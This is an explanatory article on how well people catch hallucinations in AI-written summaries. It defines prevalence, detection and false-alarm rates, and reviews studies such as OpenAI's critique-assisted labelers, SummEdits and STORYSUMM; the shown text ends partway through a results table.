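# How well human readers detect errors in AI-written summaries, and how this changes as models improve

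## What an unfaithful summary is and how its detection is measured

A large language model is a computer program that generates text after learning from very large amounts of writing. People widely use these models to summarise documents. Sometimes the summary contains statements that the document contradicts or does not support. Researchers call such a summary unfaithful and the unsupported or contradicted statements hallucinations.

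How much these statements mislead readers depends on how often models produce them and how often readers notice them. A new model generation (a group of models released in the same period) may make fewer errors than the one before it, but the remaining errors may be harder to notice. Readers could then come away with either fewer or more false ideas about the document. Calculating which is the case requires stricter definitions than the everyday word "mistake" provides.

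### Faithfulness and truth

A summary is faithful when its source text supports every statement in it, whether or not those statements are true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of AI-written summaries in which human annotators marked the errors, gives the example of a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage stating that water is odourless is unfaithful, though true. A summary that repeats a falsehood from its source is still faithful. Readers who know a subject well can therefore accept an unsupported sentence because they know it is true, or flag a supported one because they know it is false.

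Some researchers think this standard is too strict. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, argued that added material is acceptable if it is correct and improves the summary. For example, a BBC article about a candidate for mayor of London never gave the year of the election, but a model correctly added "2016", as the journalist's own summary had. Their results weaken the argument, at least for the systems of that time, since over 90% of what the models added from outside the article was wrong. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, raise the objection again with much newer models. They argue that checking against the source alone treats a human writer's helpful explanation and a model's invention as the same fault. When they checked this way, human-written summaries scored below the average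 of five models on only one of five datasets, and they recovered once the checks used outside knowledge. That dataset consists of science news, and its instructions invited writers to explain technical terms, while the instructions for the other four forbade outside information. So part of the disagreement is about what the summariser was supposed to do. The strict standard seems right for someone who asks only for a summary of a given document, because they will take each sentence as a report of what it says.

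Its boundary is still hard to define. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) try to define it with logic in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*. Let D be the document, E world knowledge outside it, and s a sentence of the summary; D ⊨ s means s follows from D.

- The sentence is supported if D ⊨ s.
- It is contradicting if D ⊨ not-s.
- It is fabricated if the document settles it neither way and even D and E together do not imply it.
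- It is "out-dependent" if D alone does not imply it but D and E together do.

In their example of an out-dependent sentence, the document describes Jack Nicklaus as the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament. Only a reader who knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket can connect the two. The summary sentence is unfaithful under the strict standard. Many annotators (people who judge summaries against their sources for researchers) would accept it without hesitation, but others would flag it.

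Grey cases are common enough to affect measured error rates. In the collection that Ding and colleagues built, about 15% of sentences were contradicting or fabricated and a further 9% were out-dependent, so counting the out-dependent sentences as errors raises the rate from 15% to 24%. How grey cases are counted can also change which model looks better. When Bao and colleagues counted only clear and unwelcome errors, 39% of GPT-4o's summaries were at fault, against 44% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5-Turbo. When they added questionable cases and harmless additions, GPT-4o did worse, at 66% against 62%. These gaps amount to two or three summaries out of about sixty per model, and the percentages are not everyday error rates, because the collection holds only summaries on which automatic checkers had disagreed.

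### Contradiction, unsupported content, overstatement and omission

Take an invented source:

> The town of Velby ran a night bus for six months in 2024. Of the 212 passengers who answered a survey, 61% reported feeling safer on their way home. The trial cost 40,000 euros more than planned. The council will decide in March whether to continue it.

And a summary of it:

> Velby ran a night bus for a year. Most of the passengers were students. Night buses make people feel safer. The council will decide in March whether to continue the service.

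"For a year" contradicts the source. The sentence about students is unsupported because, although it may be true, the source neither supports nor contradicts it. The third sentence is an overstatement because it describes people in general, while the source describes 61% of the people who answered one survey in one town. The last sentence is faithful. The summary also omits the extra 40,000 euros, but this omission doesn't make any of its sentences wrong.

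Much of the literature calls contradictions "intrinsic" hallucinations and unsupported additions "extrinsic" ones. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) gives the example of an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Saying that the FDA rejected the vaccine would be an intrinsic hallucination, and adding that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine would be an extrinsic one if the article never mentions those trials. Maynez and colleagues had earlier used "intrinsic" somewhat more broadly, for any misuse of material found in the document. This included claims that the document merely failed to confirm, such as calling Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", so their count of intrinsic errors includes some that are not contradictions.

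Overstatement is the kind of unfaithfulness most easily mistaken for ordinary compression. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for three forms of it in summaries of scientific texts. A summary may omit the quantity or the group studied and generalize to a whole category. It may present a past result as a general truth, as when "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats among coffee drinkers becomes "does not significantly increase" them. Or it may turn a finding into advice. One abstract reported that a procedure on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients, and the model's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option". Peters and Chin-Yee judged claims against the scope of the original text, regardless of whether other evidence justified the broader claim,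 so they measured faithfulness in the strict sense. Careful readers might not consider every change of tense an error, which would partly explain a low detection rate for such cases.

An overstatement makes a summary unfaithful because the source does not support it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which deals with financial texts, includes dropped qualifiers and over-generalisation among its ten kinds of hallucination. An omission adds no statement to check against the source, and every summary has to omit something. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of instructions for patients leaving hospital, therefore restricts the term to missing information that is clinically important and necessary for safe care. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* separates omissions from inaccuracies and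 hallucinations. Other schemes put them all on one list, such as *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which covers summaries of conversations and in which a missed turn of the dialogue appears alongside exaggeration and invented content. For the same summaries, an error rate that includes omissions will be higher than one that does not.

The kinds of error also differ in how much work they take to detect. To catch "for a year", a reader needs to find only one sentence in the source. To be sure that the students are invented, a reader has to check the whole source for any mention of them. That source is four sentences long in the Velby example but might be forty pages elsewhere. Ding and colleagues observed that their annotators spent more time locating the relevant evidence than on anything else, and Bao and colleagues remark that searching for matching words helps little because modern models rephrase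 so freely. Both teams built software that highlights the likely passages, which ordinary readers don't have.

### Prevalence, detection and what gets through

Four rates describe what happens when a reader checks a batch of summaries. Error prevalence, p, is the share of summaries that contain at least one unfaithful statement. The detection rate, d, is the share of those unfaithful summaries that the reader flags. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of faithful summaries that the reader flags wrongly. The undetected error rate is the share of all summaries that are unfaithful and get past the reader:

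p(1 − d)

A person who relies on checked summaries may want a slightly different figure, the chance that a summary is flawed given that the reader passed it. Passed summaries are of two sorts, flawed ones that the reader missed and faithful ones that the reader rightly let through, so the chance is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that an older model's summaries are flawed 40% of the time and that the reader catches 60% of the flawed ones. A newer model halves the prevalence to 20%, but its errors are subtler and the reader catches only 30%. The false alarm rate is 10% for both. Out of 100 summaries from each model:

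| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed, and the reader flags it | 24 | 6 |
| Flawed, and the reader passes it | 16 | 14 |
| Faithful, and the reader flags it | 6 | 8 |
| Faithful, and the reader passes it | 54 | 72 |
| Flawed share of passed summaries | 16 of 70 (23%) | 14 of 86 (16%) |

Detection has halved, but slightly fewer errors get through. A headline reporting that readers now miss 70% of errors instead of 40% would be correct but would mislead people about how well-informed the readers are. But if detection for the newer model fell below 20%, more than 16 flawed summaries in every 100 would get past readers, making the newer model worse by that count. The flawed share of passed summaries would still be lower than with the older model, even if the reader caught nothing (20 of 92, or 22%), because the reader would pass many more faithful summaries. Since the two measures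 can disagree, a study should state which one it uses.

The reader's flags also become less reliable. With the older model, 24 of 30 flags are correct, but with the newer model only 6 of 14 are. A reader whose flags are wrong more often than right may well stop raising them, or colleagues may stop listening.

Medicine has long used the same quantities under other names. As Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues explain in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (2021), the detection rate of a diagnostic test is its sensitivity, and one minus the false alarm rate is its specificity. The share of negative results that are truly negative is the negative predictive value, so the second formula above is one minus that value. Predictive values depend on how common the disease is. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market* describes a test with 90%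 sensitivity and 80% specificity, whose negative results are right 89% of the time where half the people have the condition and 99% of the time where one in twenty has it. Similarly, a low share of flaws among passed summaries may be due entirely to the model making few errors. Comparisons of readers should therefore use d and f, while comparisons of models should also include prevalence, because it affects how many flawed summaries users receive.

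Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity as a stable property of a test but note that in practice it can vary with prevalence, and it quite possibly does when people search for rare things. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's regular screening workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 images in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. The setting changed along with the prevalence, so rarity may not explain the whole difference, but the direction fits a large body of laboratory work. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) attributes the effect in that work mainly to people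 requiring more evidence before they report a target when targets are rare.

If something similar happens with text, d may fall when a newer model makes fewer errors, even if each error is as visible as before. This is still a guess, because the experiments used images, and Caruso and colleagues cite several tasks in which the effect appeared only when people received feedback on their answers. Readers of summaries seldom get such feedback.

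### Balanced accuracy and agreement beyond chance

The simplest score for a reader is accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. It is useless in the example above because it stays the same even though the reader's ability to find errors halves. The reader correctly judges 78 of the older model's summaries (24 unfaithful ones flagged and 54 faithful ones passed) and 78 of the newer model's (6 flagged and 72 passed). Someone who passed all of the newer model's summaries unread would do better, scoring 80%.

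Balanced accuracy corrects this by averaging the share of unfaithful summaries that the reader flags and the share of faithful ones that the reader passes. Guessing scores 50%, and so does passing everything. The reader in the example scores 75% with the older model and 60% with the newer. But readers or detectors that make very different errors can get the same score. Ding and colleagues tested a range of automatic error detectors, two of which had similar scores of 60.4% and 58.9%. The first, the language model DeepSeek-V3, caught 21% of the unfaithful sentences and, the published figures imply, raised almost no false alarms. The second, a method based on word probabilities, caught 48% but wrongly flagged about 30% of the faithful sentences. An editor checking a legal brief and one skimming a newsletter would choose different detectors. Balanced accuracy is therefore much more informative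 when it is reported with d and f.

Chance-corrected agreement answers a related worry about the annotators. Two people who each pass nearly every summary will agree nearly always, whether or not they have read anything. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, if the true state of each summary is treated as the second opinion, the reader's 78% corresponds to a kappa of 0.52 for the older model and 0.23 for the newer. Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle but allows any number of annotators. After their annotators had discussed their labels, Bao and colleagues report an alpha of 0.75 for summaries labelled either consistent or clearly wrong, and 0.58 once they added a middle category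 for questionable ones. In the first round, when the annotators worked alone, alpha was in places as low as 0, even though most of them were specialists in this kind of error.

High agreement is still no proof of correctness. Two annotators who overlook the same invented detail agree about it completely.

### Natural errors and planted errors

To calculate any of the rates defined so far, researchers need to know which summaries are flawed. Nobody knows this at the outset when the errors are natural, meaning that the model made them by itself. Researchers therefore ask annotators to compare the summaries with their sources, and treat the annotators' verdicts, called reference labels, as the truth. Errors that every annotator misses are not counted.

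Errors that annotators miss can substantially distort these measurements. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries are flawed, but the annotators find only 12. A reader then flags 9 of those 12 and one of the 8 that the annotators missed. Scored against the annotators' labels, the reader has a detection rate of 75% and one false alarm, and 3% of all summaries have undetected errors. In fact, the reader caught 10 of the 20 flawed summaries, or 50%, the supposed false alarm was correct, and 10% of all summaries have undetected errors. In this example, the labels overstate the detection rate and put the prevalence of flawed summaries at 12% instead of 20%.

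This problem is worse when a study compares model generations. If a newer model's errors are harder for everyone to see, annotators will miss a larger share of them too, and those errors will go uncounted. The study will then overstate the drop in error prevalence and understate the drop in detection. More annotators, longer discussion and automatic cross-checks reduce the problem but can't remove it, because text has no equivalent of the biopsies that confirmed which mammograms in Evans and colleagues' study showed cancer.

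Planted errors get round this. The experimenter takes a summary believed faithful, puts an error into it on purpose, and so knows where it is. *InFi-Check* (2026) does it with a language model: the model writes a summary, matches each sentence to the sentences of the document that support it, and then follows a set of steps to turn the correct summary into a false one, for instance by swapping one name for another. A reader who passes the altered summary has missed an error, and no later discovery can change that verdict. (The false alarm rate is less secure. The original summary may have contained a natural error, in which case a sharp-eyed reader who flags it loses a point.)

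Planting errors makes a study less realistic. The experimenter, or the experimenter's model, chooses what the errors look like, and a swapped name may be far easier to spot than a lost qualifier. Experimenters also decide how many errors to plant, so such a study can measure d and f but not p. If they plant errors in half the summaries, readers may be more alert than they would be at work, as the radiologists perhaps were in the laboratory. And if every text gets the same kinds of error, the results can show how readers perform but not how the errors models make are changing. The mammogram study, which hid real cases with known answers in real work, comes close to the ideal that research on summaries should aim for.

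### Detecting errors and detecting AI authorship

Researchers have separately studied whether people can tell that a machine wrote a text. Poor results on that task are not evidence that people miss AI errors, because the two abilities are distinct. A reader may recognise a model's style and still believe every false sentence, or may find a mistake by comparing the summary with its source without knowing who wrote it.

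In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with a background in machine learning or statistics could tell how a research paper's abstract had been produced. Each abstract was either written by the paper's authors, written by the authors and then edited by a language model, or written by the model from the full paper. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small one. The 33 participants made 98 guesses and got 35 right, or 36%, compared with the third expected by chance. They correctly identified three of the 33 abstracts written entirely by the model. Some of the cues they relied on misled them. For example, one participant took needlessly complicated phrasing as a sign of machine writing when a human had written it.

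Participants also rated how trustworthy and clear the abstracts were. The researchers did not ask them to check any abstract against its paper, and did not record whether the model's versions contained errors. The study therefore gives no value for p, d or f. A participant who mistook a model's abstract for human work may have been reading a faithful one.

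## Summaries with deliberately planted flaws

For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI paid some people to hide flaws in summaries and others to look for them. With the source and no time limit, the readers found the hidden flaw 27% of the time. When a language model gave them possible criticisms, they found it 45% of the time.

### How the experiment worked

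The source texts were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, mostly news, of very roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words. Each summary was at most a paragraph long and answered a question about one aspect of a text, such as what happened to a particular character. For each question, one of OpenAI's labelers, who were contractors fluent in English and paid hourly, wrote both an honest summary and a misleading one, and a language model wrote another. The labelers were told to make the misleading summary clearly wrong, but in a way that would take a reader a long time to recognise. It could contradict a hard-to-find part of the text or leave out an important detail. The labeler then wrote down the "intended critique", the criticism a reader ought to make. Researchers have since planted errors in medical drafts that doctors check.

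Other labelers criticised the three summaries (the model's, the honest one and the misleading one), either unaided or with the model's help, which made six conditions. Each question went to a different person for each condition, and none of them had seen the text before. Saunders and colleagues told them to read only as much of the text as they needed, to list as many criticisms as they could think of, and to take enough time to cover every possible criticism in at least 90% of cases. The labelers took up to about ten minutes, a short time for reading nearly 3,000 words and writing comments, so some may have skimmed.

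Labelers who received help saw up to eight distinct criticisms from the same model that had produced the model-written summaries. The criticisms were sorted by the model's own estimate of how helpful each one was, which appeared beside it. Labelers could copy a criticism into their own list with one click and then edit it, but they edited only 15% of the ones they used.

One of the texts described the state institutions of Azerbaijan. The honest summary said the Ministry of Internal Affairs works to prevent offences by "the police service and ministry staff", and in the misleading version the labeler replaced the police service with judges. The unaided reader complained about two omissions but missed the false mention of judges, while the aided reader adopted a model-written criticism that identified it. Both versions also said the Prosecutor's Office protects ordinary citizens, which the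 text does not list among its duties. An unaided reader of the honest version noticed this, but neither reader of the misleading version did. Other planted flaws were much easier to detect. In a story where soldiers take away a girl's father, the misleading summary said they took her mother, and the unaided reader caught the error.

### What the labelers found

| | Unaided | With model-written critiques |
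|---|---|---|
| Intended flaw found | 27% ± 5 | 45% ± 5 |
| Critiques of misleading summaries judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model summaries with at least one reported flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model summaries, out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged whether a reader had found the intended flaw and whether the other criticisms were valid. The ± figures are one standard error, so the true unaided rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 37%. Assuming the groups are independent, the 18-point improvement is roughly two and a half times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

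The 27% is a detection rate for individual planted flaws, not the share of flawed summaries that readers flag. The unaided reader of the Azerbaijan summary flagged it for its omissions but still counts as having missed the planted flaw. Some of the planted flaws were omissions, which don't make a summary unfaithful in the strict sense, and Saunders and colleagues give a single figure for all kinds of flaws. Most importantly, the writers were trying to fool the readers, so their flaws may be harder or easier to notice than those a model makes by accident.

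The figures for the model's own summaries are harder to interpret, because nobody knew which of those summaries were flawed. In terms of error prevalence p, detection rate d and false alarm rate f, the share of summaries that readers flag is

pd + (1 − p)f

This share rose from 54% to 78% with help. It would rise whether the model's help led readers to catch more real flaws or to object to good summaries. Most of the criticisms concerned missing content, and those about inaccuracy increased less.

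The planted flaws partly settle this question. Readers helped by AI critiques found more of these flaws, and the share of their criticisms that were valid hardly changed. But they made more criticisms overall, so the number of invalid ones rose too. The published figures imply about 0.23 invalid criticisms per misleading summary without help and 0.39 with it. The effect on the false alarm rate remains unknown because every summary in this check had a flaw. Someone who wants to use AI critiques on mostly faithful summaries would need that rate more than any of the other figures.

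### Stronger models and fewer complaints

Saunders and colleagues also had labelers judge summaries from models of differing capability. The labelers found nothing to criticise in under 15% of the weakest models' summaries and in over 30% of the strongest models'.

Part of this is probably real improvement. But a summary can escape criticism because it has no flaw or because the reader missed the flaw. Leaving false alarms aside, readers pass a share of 1 − pd. Suppose that 95% of a weak model's summaries have some flaw, which is plausible when omissions count, and that readers catch 90% of the flawed ones. They then pass 14.5% of all summaries. Two quite different stronger models would raise that to about 30%:

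| | Weak model | Stronger model with fewer flaws | Stronger model with better-hidden flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of flaws | 95% | 78% | 95% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 90% | 74% |
| Summaries passed | 14.5% | 30% | 30% |
| Flawed summaries passed, as a share of all | 9.5% | 8% | 25% |

The readers' verdicts would look the same for both stronger models, even though readers miss slightly fewer flawed summaries from one than from the weak model, and more than twice as many from the other.

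To separate how hard flaws were to criticise from how common they were, the team kept only summaries in which a labeler had found something to criticise. Models of various sizes then wrote criticisms of these summaries, and people judged whether the criticisms were helpful. The stronger models' summaries were still harder to criticise, so a higher share of flawless summaries can't explain the result.

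This is evidence that flaws become harder to find as models improve, but the critics were models, not people. The filter kept only summaries in which human labelers had found at least one flaw, so the result gives no human detection rate. It also removed any summary whose flaws they had overlooked, and those summaries would contain the best-hidden flaws. The result could also arise because stronger models' flawed summaries contain fewer flaws. If they contain one flaw each and a weaker model's contain three, a critic has fewer chances to make a valid complaint, even if each flaw is just as visible.

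When models criticised their own summaries, the stronger models produced helpful criticisms more often, even though their summaries were harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to expect this to hold in general, and their results on artificial tasks such as addition and alphabetical sorting were less consistent.

They also found that the models' written criticisms left out some of what the models could detect. They chose the better summary in each pair using either the model's numerical score for whether a summary had flaws or people's judgements of how severe the model's written criticisms were. Choosing by the numerical score gave better summaries, and its advantage stayed about the same as models got larger. People who rely on a model's criticisms may therefore miss flaws that affect its scores but don't appear in its criticisms.

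### Why people scored 91% on SummEdits

A year after the OpenAI experiment, *SummEdits* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) estimated human performance at 90.9% on a task that sounds very similar. GPT-4, the best model tested, scored 82.4%.

The team, at the software company Salesforce, started with short summaries and had an annotator check each one against its document, discarding any with a fault. GPT-3.5-Turbo then produced about 30 slightly altered versions of each remaining summary. The same annotator labelled every version as consistent with the document, inconsistent or borderline. The collection has 6,348 altered summaries of ten kinds of text, including news, US bills, scenes from Shakespeare and sales calls. Of these summaries, 37% are consistent. On average, an edit added 3.6 words and removed 3.5. One edit changed "forced" to "not required" in the statement that the European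 Commission's employees "are now forced to delete TikTok" from their work devices.

The human score comes from the 1,419 altered summaries that more than one annotator labelled, and it measures how well annotators reproduced each other's verdicts. They worked under favourable conditions. They had just read the document and confirmed that the original summary was faithful, and the screen showed which words had been removed and added in each altered version. They only had to decide whether changing those few words had made a true sentence false.

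GPT-4 received only the document and the altered summary. When Laban and colleagues also gave it the original summary, its score rose to 88.9%, two points below the human estimate. Most of the apparent human lead over GPT-4 therefore comes from people having seen the original summary.

The same advantage explains much of the gap with OpenAI's 27%, but that figure is a detection rate, while the SummEdits scores are balanced accuracies. A reader who caught 27% of errors and never raised a false alarm would have a balanced accuracy of 63.5%. A balanced accuracy of 90.9% requires a detection rate of at least 82%. The gap therefore looks smaller in balanced accuracy, but detection rates still differ by at least 55 points.

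Text length probably accounts for little of that. Most SummEdits documents have fewer than 2,000 words, and some, such as abstracts of research papers, are much shorter, but the range overlaps with OpenAI's. The two tasks differ more in how the work was spread. A SummEdits annotator read a document once and then judged about 30 versions of one summary, while an OpenAI labeler had to search an unfamiliar text for a flaw that might be anywhere.

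The flaws also differed in kind. OpenAI's writers chose flaws meant to escape notice and could leave information out. GPT-3.5-Turbo made small local changes, often several to a summary, which gives a checker more to find. The average balanced accuracy of the automatic detectors that Laban and colleagues tested rose from 59% when an inconsistent summary contained one type of edit to 74% when it contained four. The detectors caught added negations most easily and had the most trouble with altered names or phrases. Laban and colleagues give no such breakdown for people.

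Differences in the annotators' experience seem a weaker explanation. Laban and colleagues hired two professionals, had them practise on ten summaries with feedback, and did some of the labelling themselves. OpenAI's contract labelers also had experience, because they wrote and criticised summaries over several rounds of data collection.

The scoring rules, however, favoured the SummEdits annotators. An "inconsistent" verdict counted as correct whatever the reason for it, whereas an OpenAI labeler had to name the intended flaw. Laban and colleagues also dropped the borderline cases, about 6% of the altered summaries. This raised agreement (Cohen's kappa) from 0.82 to 0.92 among the summaries with several annotators.

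Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes to the gap is a judgement. Showing readers the changes seems to have mattered most, because it removed the search that takes up most of a reader's effort. People who read an ordinary AI-written summary have no verified original to compare it with and no marked words, so their situation is much closer to that of OpenAI's labelers, and the 90.9% is weak evidence of how well they would do.

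### Help from newer models

It is hard to say whether newer models' critiques help readers as much as those of 2022 did, because recent trials have mostly tested related tasks. None of the trials described below repeats OpenAI's comparison of aided and unaided readers on summaries with known flaws.

Newer models still flag errors that aren't there. In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) used GPT-4 to check summaries that models had written from sets of eight research abstracts, then inspected about a hundred of its verdicts themselves. They agreed every time GPT-4 rated a claim as supported, but only 66% of the time when it rated one as unsupported. Even so, they thought they would probably have missed many of the real errors without it, such as a summary that reported a finding when the paper's abstract stated only what the study had set out to investigate. They didn't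 test this impression by checking a comparable set unaided, and their perfect agreement with the "supported" verdicts may partly reflect having seen those verdicts first.

GPT-4o, a later model, also marked far too many errors in the summaries examined in *Real-World Summarization* (2025), often for nonsensical reasons. Asking models to be more lenient led them to mark more errors. However, the human annotators' marks were not a firm standard for judging the model. Two annotators marked 176 and 154 errors, and the overlap between their marks was 0.20 or 0.34 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, depending on how the researchers counted partial matches.

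Experts who are prepared to reject bad suggestions can still get a lot out of them. For *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025), the researchers personally reviewed candidate errors from a language model and threw out the false ones. They found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that an earlier dataset had labelled consistent. On 150 examples that two of them judged, they agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73, though in some cases they could not decide whether a suggestion was right. (Other researchers have shown GPT-4's suggestions to annotators of short-story summaries.)

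People with less expertise reject bad suggestions less reliably. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives the clearest figures, though they come from a mixture of tasks and are not specific to summary checking. On 122 questions where the AI model had low confidence, participants adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. AI help raised their accuracy by 17 points on questions the model answered correctly and made no reliable difference on the others.

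Results were better in a trial with legal documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewed default judgments, which are rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, by checking each case against a list of legal requirements. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided reviewers on every requirement, and reviewers who used it were generally more accurate still. They caught most of its wrong recommendations, and its correct ones helped them more than the wrong ones hurt. One likely reason is that the assistant was usually right. The model in the mixed-task trial was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions because the researchers had selected questions it was unsure about.

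The form of the help also matters, as Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Their raters used web searches, not a given source, to judge whether single sentences from the responses of Gemini, Google's language model, were accurate. An AI checker alone was right on about 88% of 1,918 sentences, and individual raters on about 75%. The team then compared nine kinds of help on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident and was right only about 60% of the time.

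Raters who saw the checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, up from 71% without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did significantly worse than raters without help. Raters who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right 79% of the time when the checker's verdict was correct. When it was wrong, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 62% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Showing just the search results and quotations was the only one of the nine kinds of help that reliably raised accuracy over the whole set.

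OpenAI's eight critiques were closer to verdicts than to evidence, so they probably carried the same risk. Some research supports giving readers evidence instead. *Traceable Text* (2024) describes a tool that links each phrase of a summary to the matching passage in the source. Its users answered questions about the texts faster and more accurately, especially when the summary contained hallucinations. Saunders and colleagues had less success adding supporting quotations to their model's critiques. The quotations saved labelers a little under a minute but did not help them find more flaws, and highlighting the longest matching strings of words saved almost as much time.

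The benefit may also wear off. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75% to 83%. On the low-confidence sentences, the evidence no longer made a measurable difference, and showing raters everything, including the checker's verdicts and confidence, made them less accurate than giving them no help. This may not hold for summaries. DeepMind's raters knew which sentence to judge, whereas OpenAI's labelers had to find the problem in a summary, and practice may not replace help as well on that task.

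## Short-story summaries from two generations of models

OpenAI measured how often readers find planted flaws, while *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) studied natural errors in summaries by an earlier and a later group of models. The later models made far fewer obvious errors, and readers caught nearly the same share of flawed summaries from both groups. These findings support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that errors were becoming harder to detect.

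The team collected 32 short stories, most of them under a page long, from two Reddit forums for amateur fiction. They avoided famous stories because a model might have learned from existing summaries of them. Three models summarised each story in about a paragraph, for a total of 96 summaries. The earlier models (Davinci-3, ChatGPT and Claude-2) summarised 11 of the stories, and the later ones (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude-3) summarised the other 21. Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes the rest.

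Fiction is a hard test because stories leave so much unstated. In one story, the ghost of the narrator's mother scolds him at her grave, and he answers that at least she can't hurt him or his brother any more. All three earlier models summarised this as a pleasant or comforting conversation.

### Three ways of looking for errors

Subbiah and colleagues first hired three freelance annotators through Upwork. To qualify, the annotators had to notice that a practice summary had invented a job promotion. They then judged every sentence of all 96 summaries, except those that only commented on a story's themes, and explained each objection in writing. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two annotators objected to the same sentence. The team called the summary "easy" if all three objected and "hard" if only two did. The annotators' kappa was 0.85, which many researchers would take as a sign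 that the labels were reliable.

Three of the researchers, who had not seen the annotators' labels, then acted as experts. Each judged every summary as a whole, and at first all three agreed on only 46% of the verdicts. They discussed the rest until they agreed, which brought the total time to about ten hours.

For the last procedure, GPT-4 listed several suspected errors in each summary. Its instructions did not let it answer that there were none, so it listed suspected errors in faithful summaries too. Three new Upwork annotators read the list, wrote why they agreed or disagreed with each item, and then judged the summary.

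The researchers merged the results into one set of reference labels. They counted a summary as unfaithful if either the annotators or the experts had flagged it. They reviewed each flag from the GPT-4-aided group and kept only those they thought correct. For example, they rejected a flag on the summary of a story about a family curse. GPT-4 had suggested that the narrator was not a victim of the curse because it was aimed at her father, and the annotators accepted this. But the narrator also suffers under the curse, so the summary was right to call her a victim.

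By the merged labels, 60 of the 96 summaries were unfaithful. The first three annotators, for all their agreement, had found 35.

### The Valentine's Day story

In one of the stories, a man asks a woman to be his valentine. She accepts, and he spends the next day dreaming about her and repeating that her heart is his. He cooks pasta, and when she arrives, she is puzzled to see only one plate on the table. He stabs her, taking care not to damage the heart, and eats it with the pasta, as he has done with a different woman every year.

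Claude-2's summary opens with a protagonist who "dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day", an error the annotators missed. A reader who checks the sentence against the start of the story will find much that seems to support it, because the daydreams look romantic until the ending shows that "her heart was mine" has another meaning. Subbiah and colleagues describe the error as obvious once someone points it out.

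A careful reader could defend the sentence in Claude-2's summary as the narrator's own twisted view of what he is doing, because the rest of the summary includes the murder and the meal, and the narrator himself looks forward to finding "a new love" next year. ChatGPT's summary of the same story contains a plainer error: the man prepares a meal for the woman, when in the story the single plate was for him. Only one of the three procedures detected this error.

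Errors that every procedure caught tended to concern the main events. In one story, a traveller trades a gold coin for three silver ones, but the summary gives the number as 15. Errors that some procedures missed often involved small details or slight shifts of meaning. In another story, a man turns the protagonist down and his husband insults her, and only the GPT-4-aided group noticed that the summary attributes both acts to the same man.

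### How much the choice of readers matters

Before choosing Upwork, the team compared freelancers there with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Four people from each site gave each summary a single verdict, and a summary passed if at least three of the four accepted it. The Mechanical Turk workers passed 97% of the summaries, the Upwork workers 64%, and the researchers 45%.

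These percentages probably describe only the 33 summaries by the earlier models, because they match the results that the team reports separately for that group. (Over all 96 summaries, the researchers passed 55%.) On that reading, the merged labels show how many of the 25 unfaithful summaries in the group each set of readers caught:

| Readers of the earlier models' summaries | Summaries passed | Unfaithful summaries caught, out of 25 |
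|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, one verdict per summary | 97% | at most 1 |
| Upwork, one verdict per summary | 64% | 12 |
| Upwork, sentence by sentence | 55% | 15 |
| The researchers, after discussion | 45% | 18 |

The detection rate for the same summaries therefore ranges from 4% or less to 72%, depending on who reads them and how. Only 8 of the 33 summaries (24%) were faithful by the merged labels, and even the researchers rated almost twice that many as faithful.

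The Mechanical Turk figure is so low that many of the workers may not have compared the summaries with the stories at all. Subbiah and colleagues advise against using the site for this kind of work. If one study has Upwork freelancers check an old model's summaries and a later study has Mechanical Turk workers check a new model's, detection will appear to have fallen sharply even if the models make identical errors.

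### What each procedure caught

| All 96 summaries | Unfaithful summaries caught, out of 60 | Faithful summaries flagged, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 35 (58%) | 0 |
| Experts | 43 (72%) | 0 |
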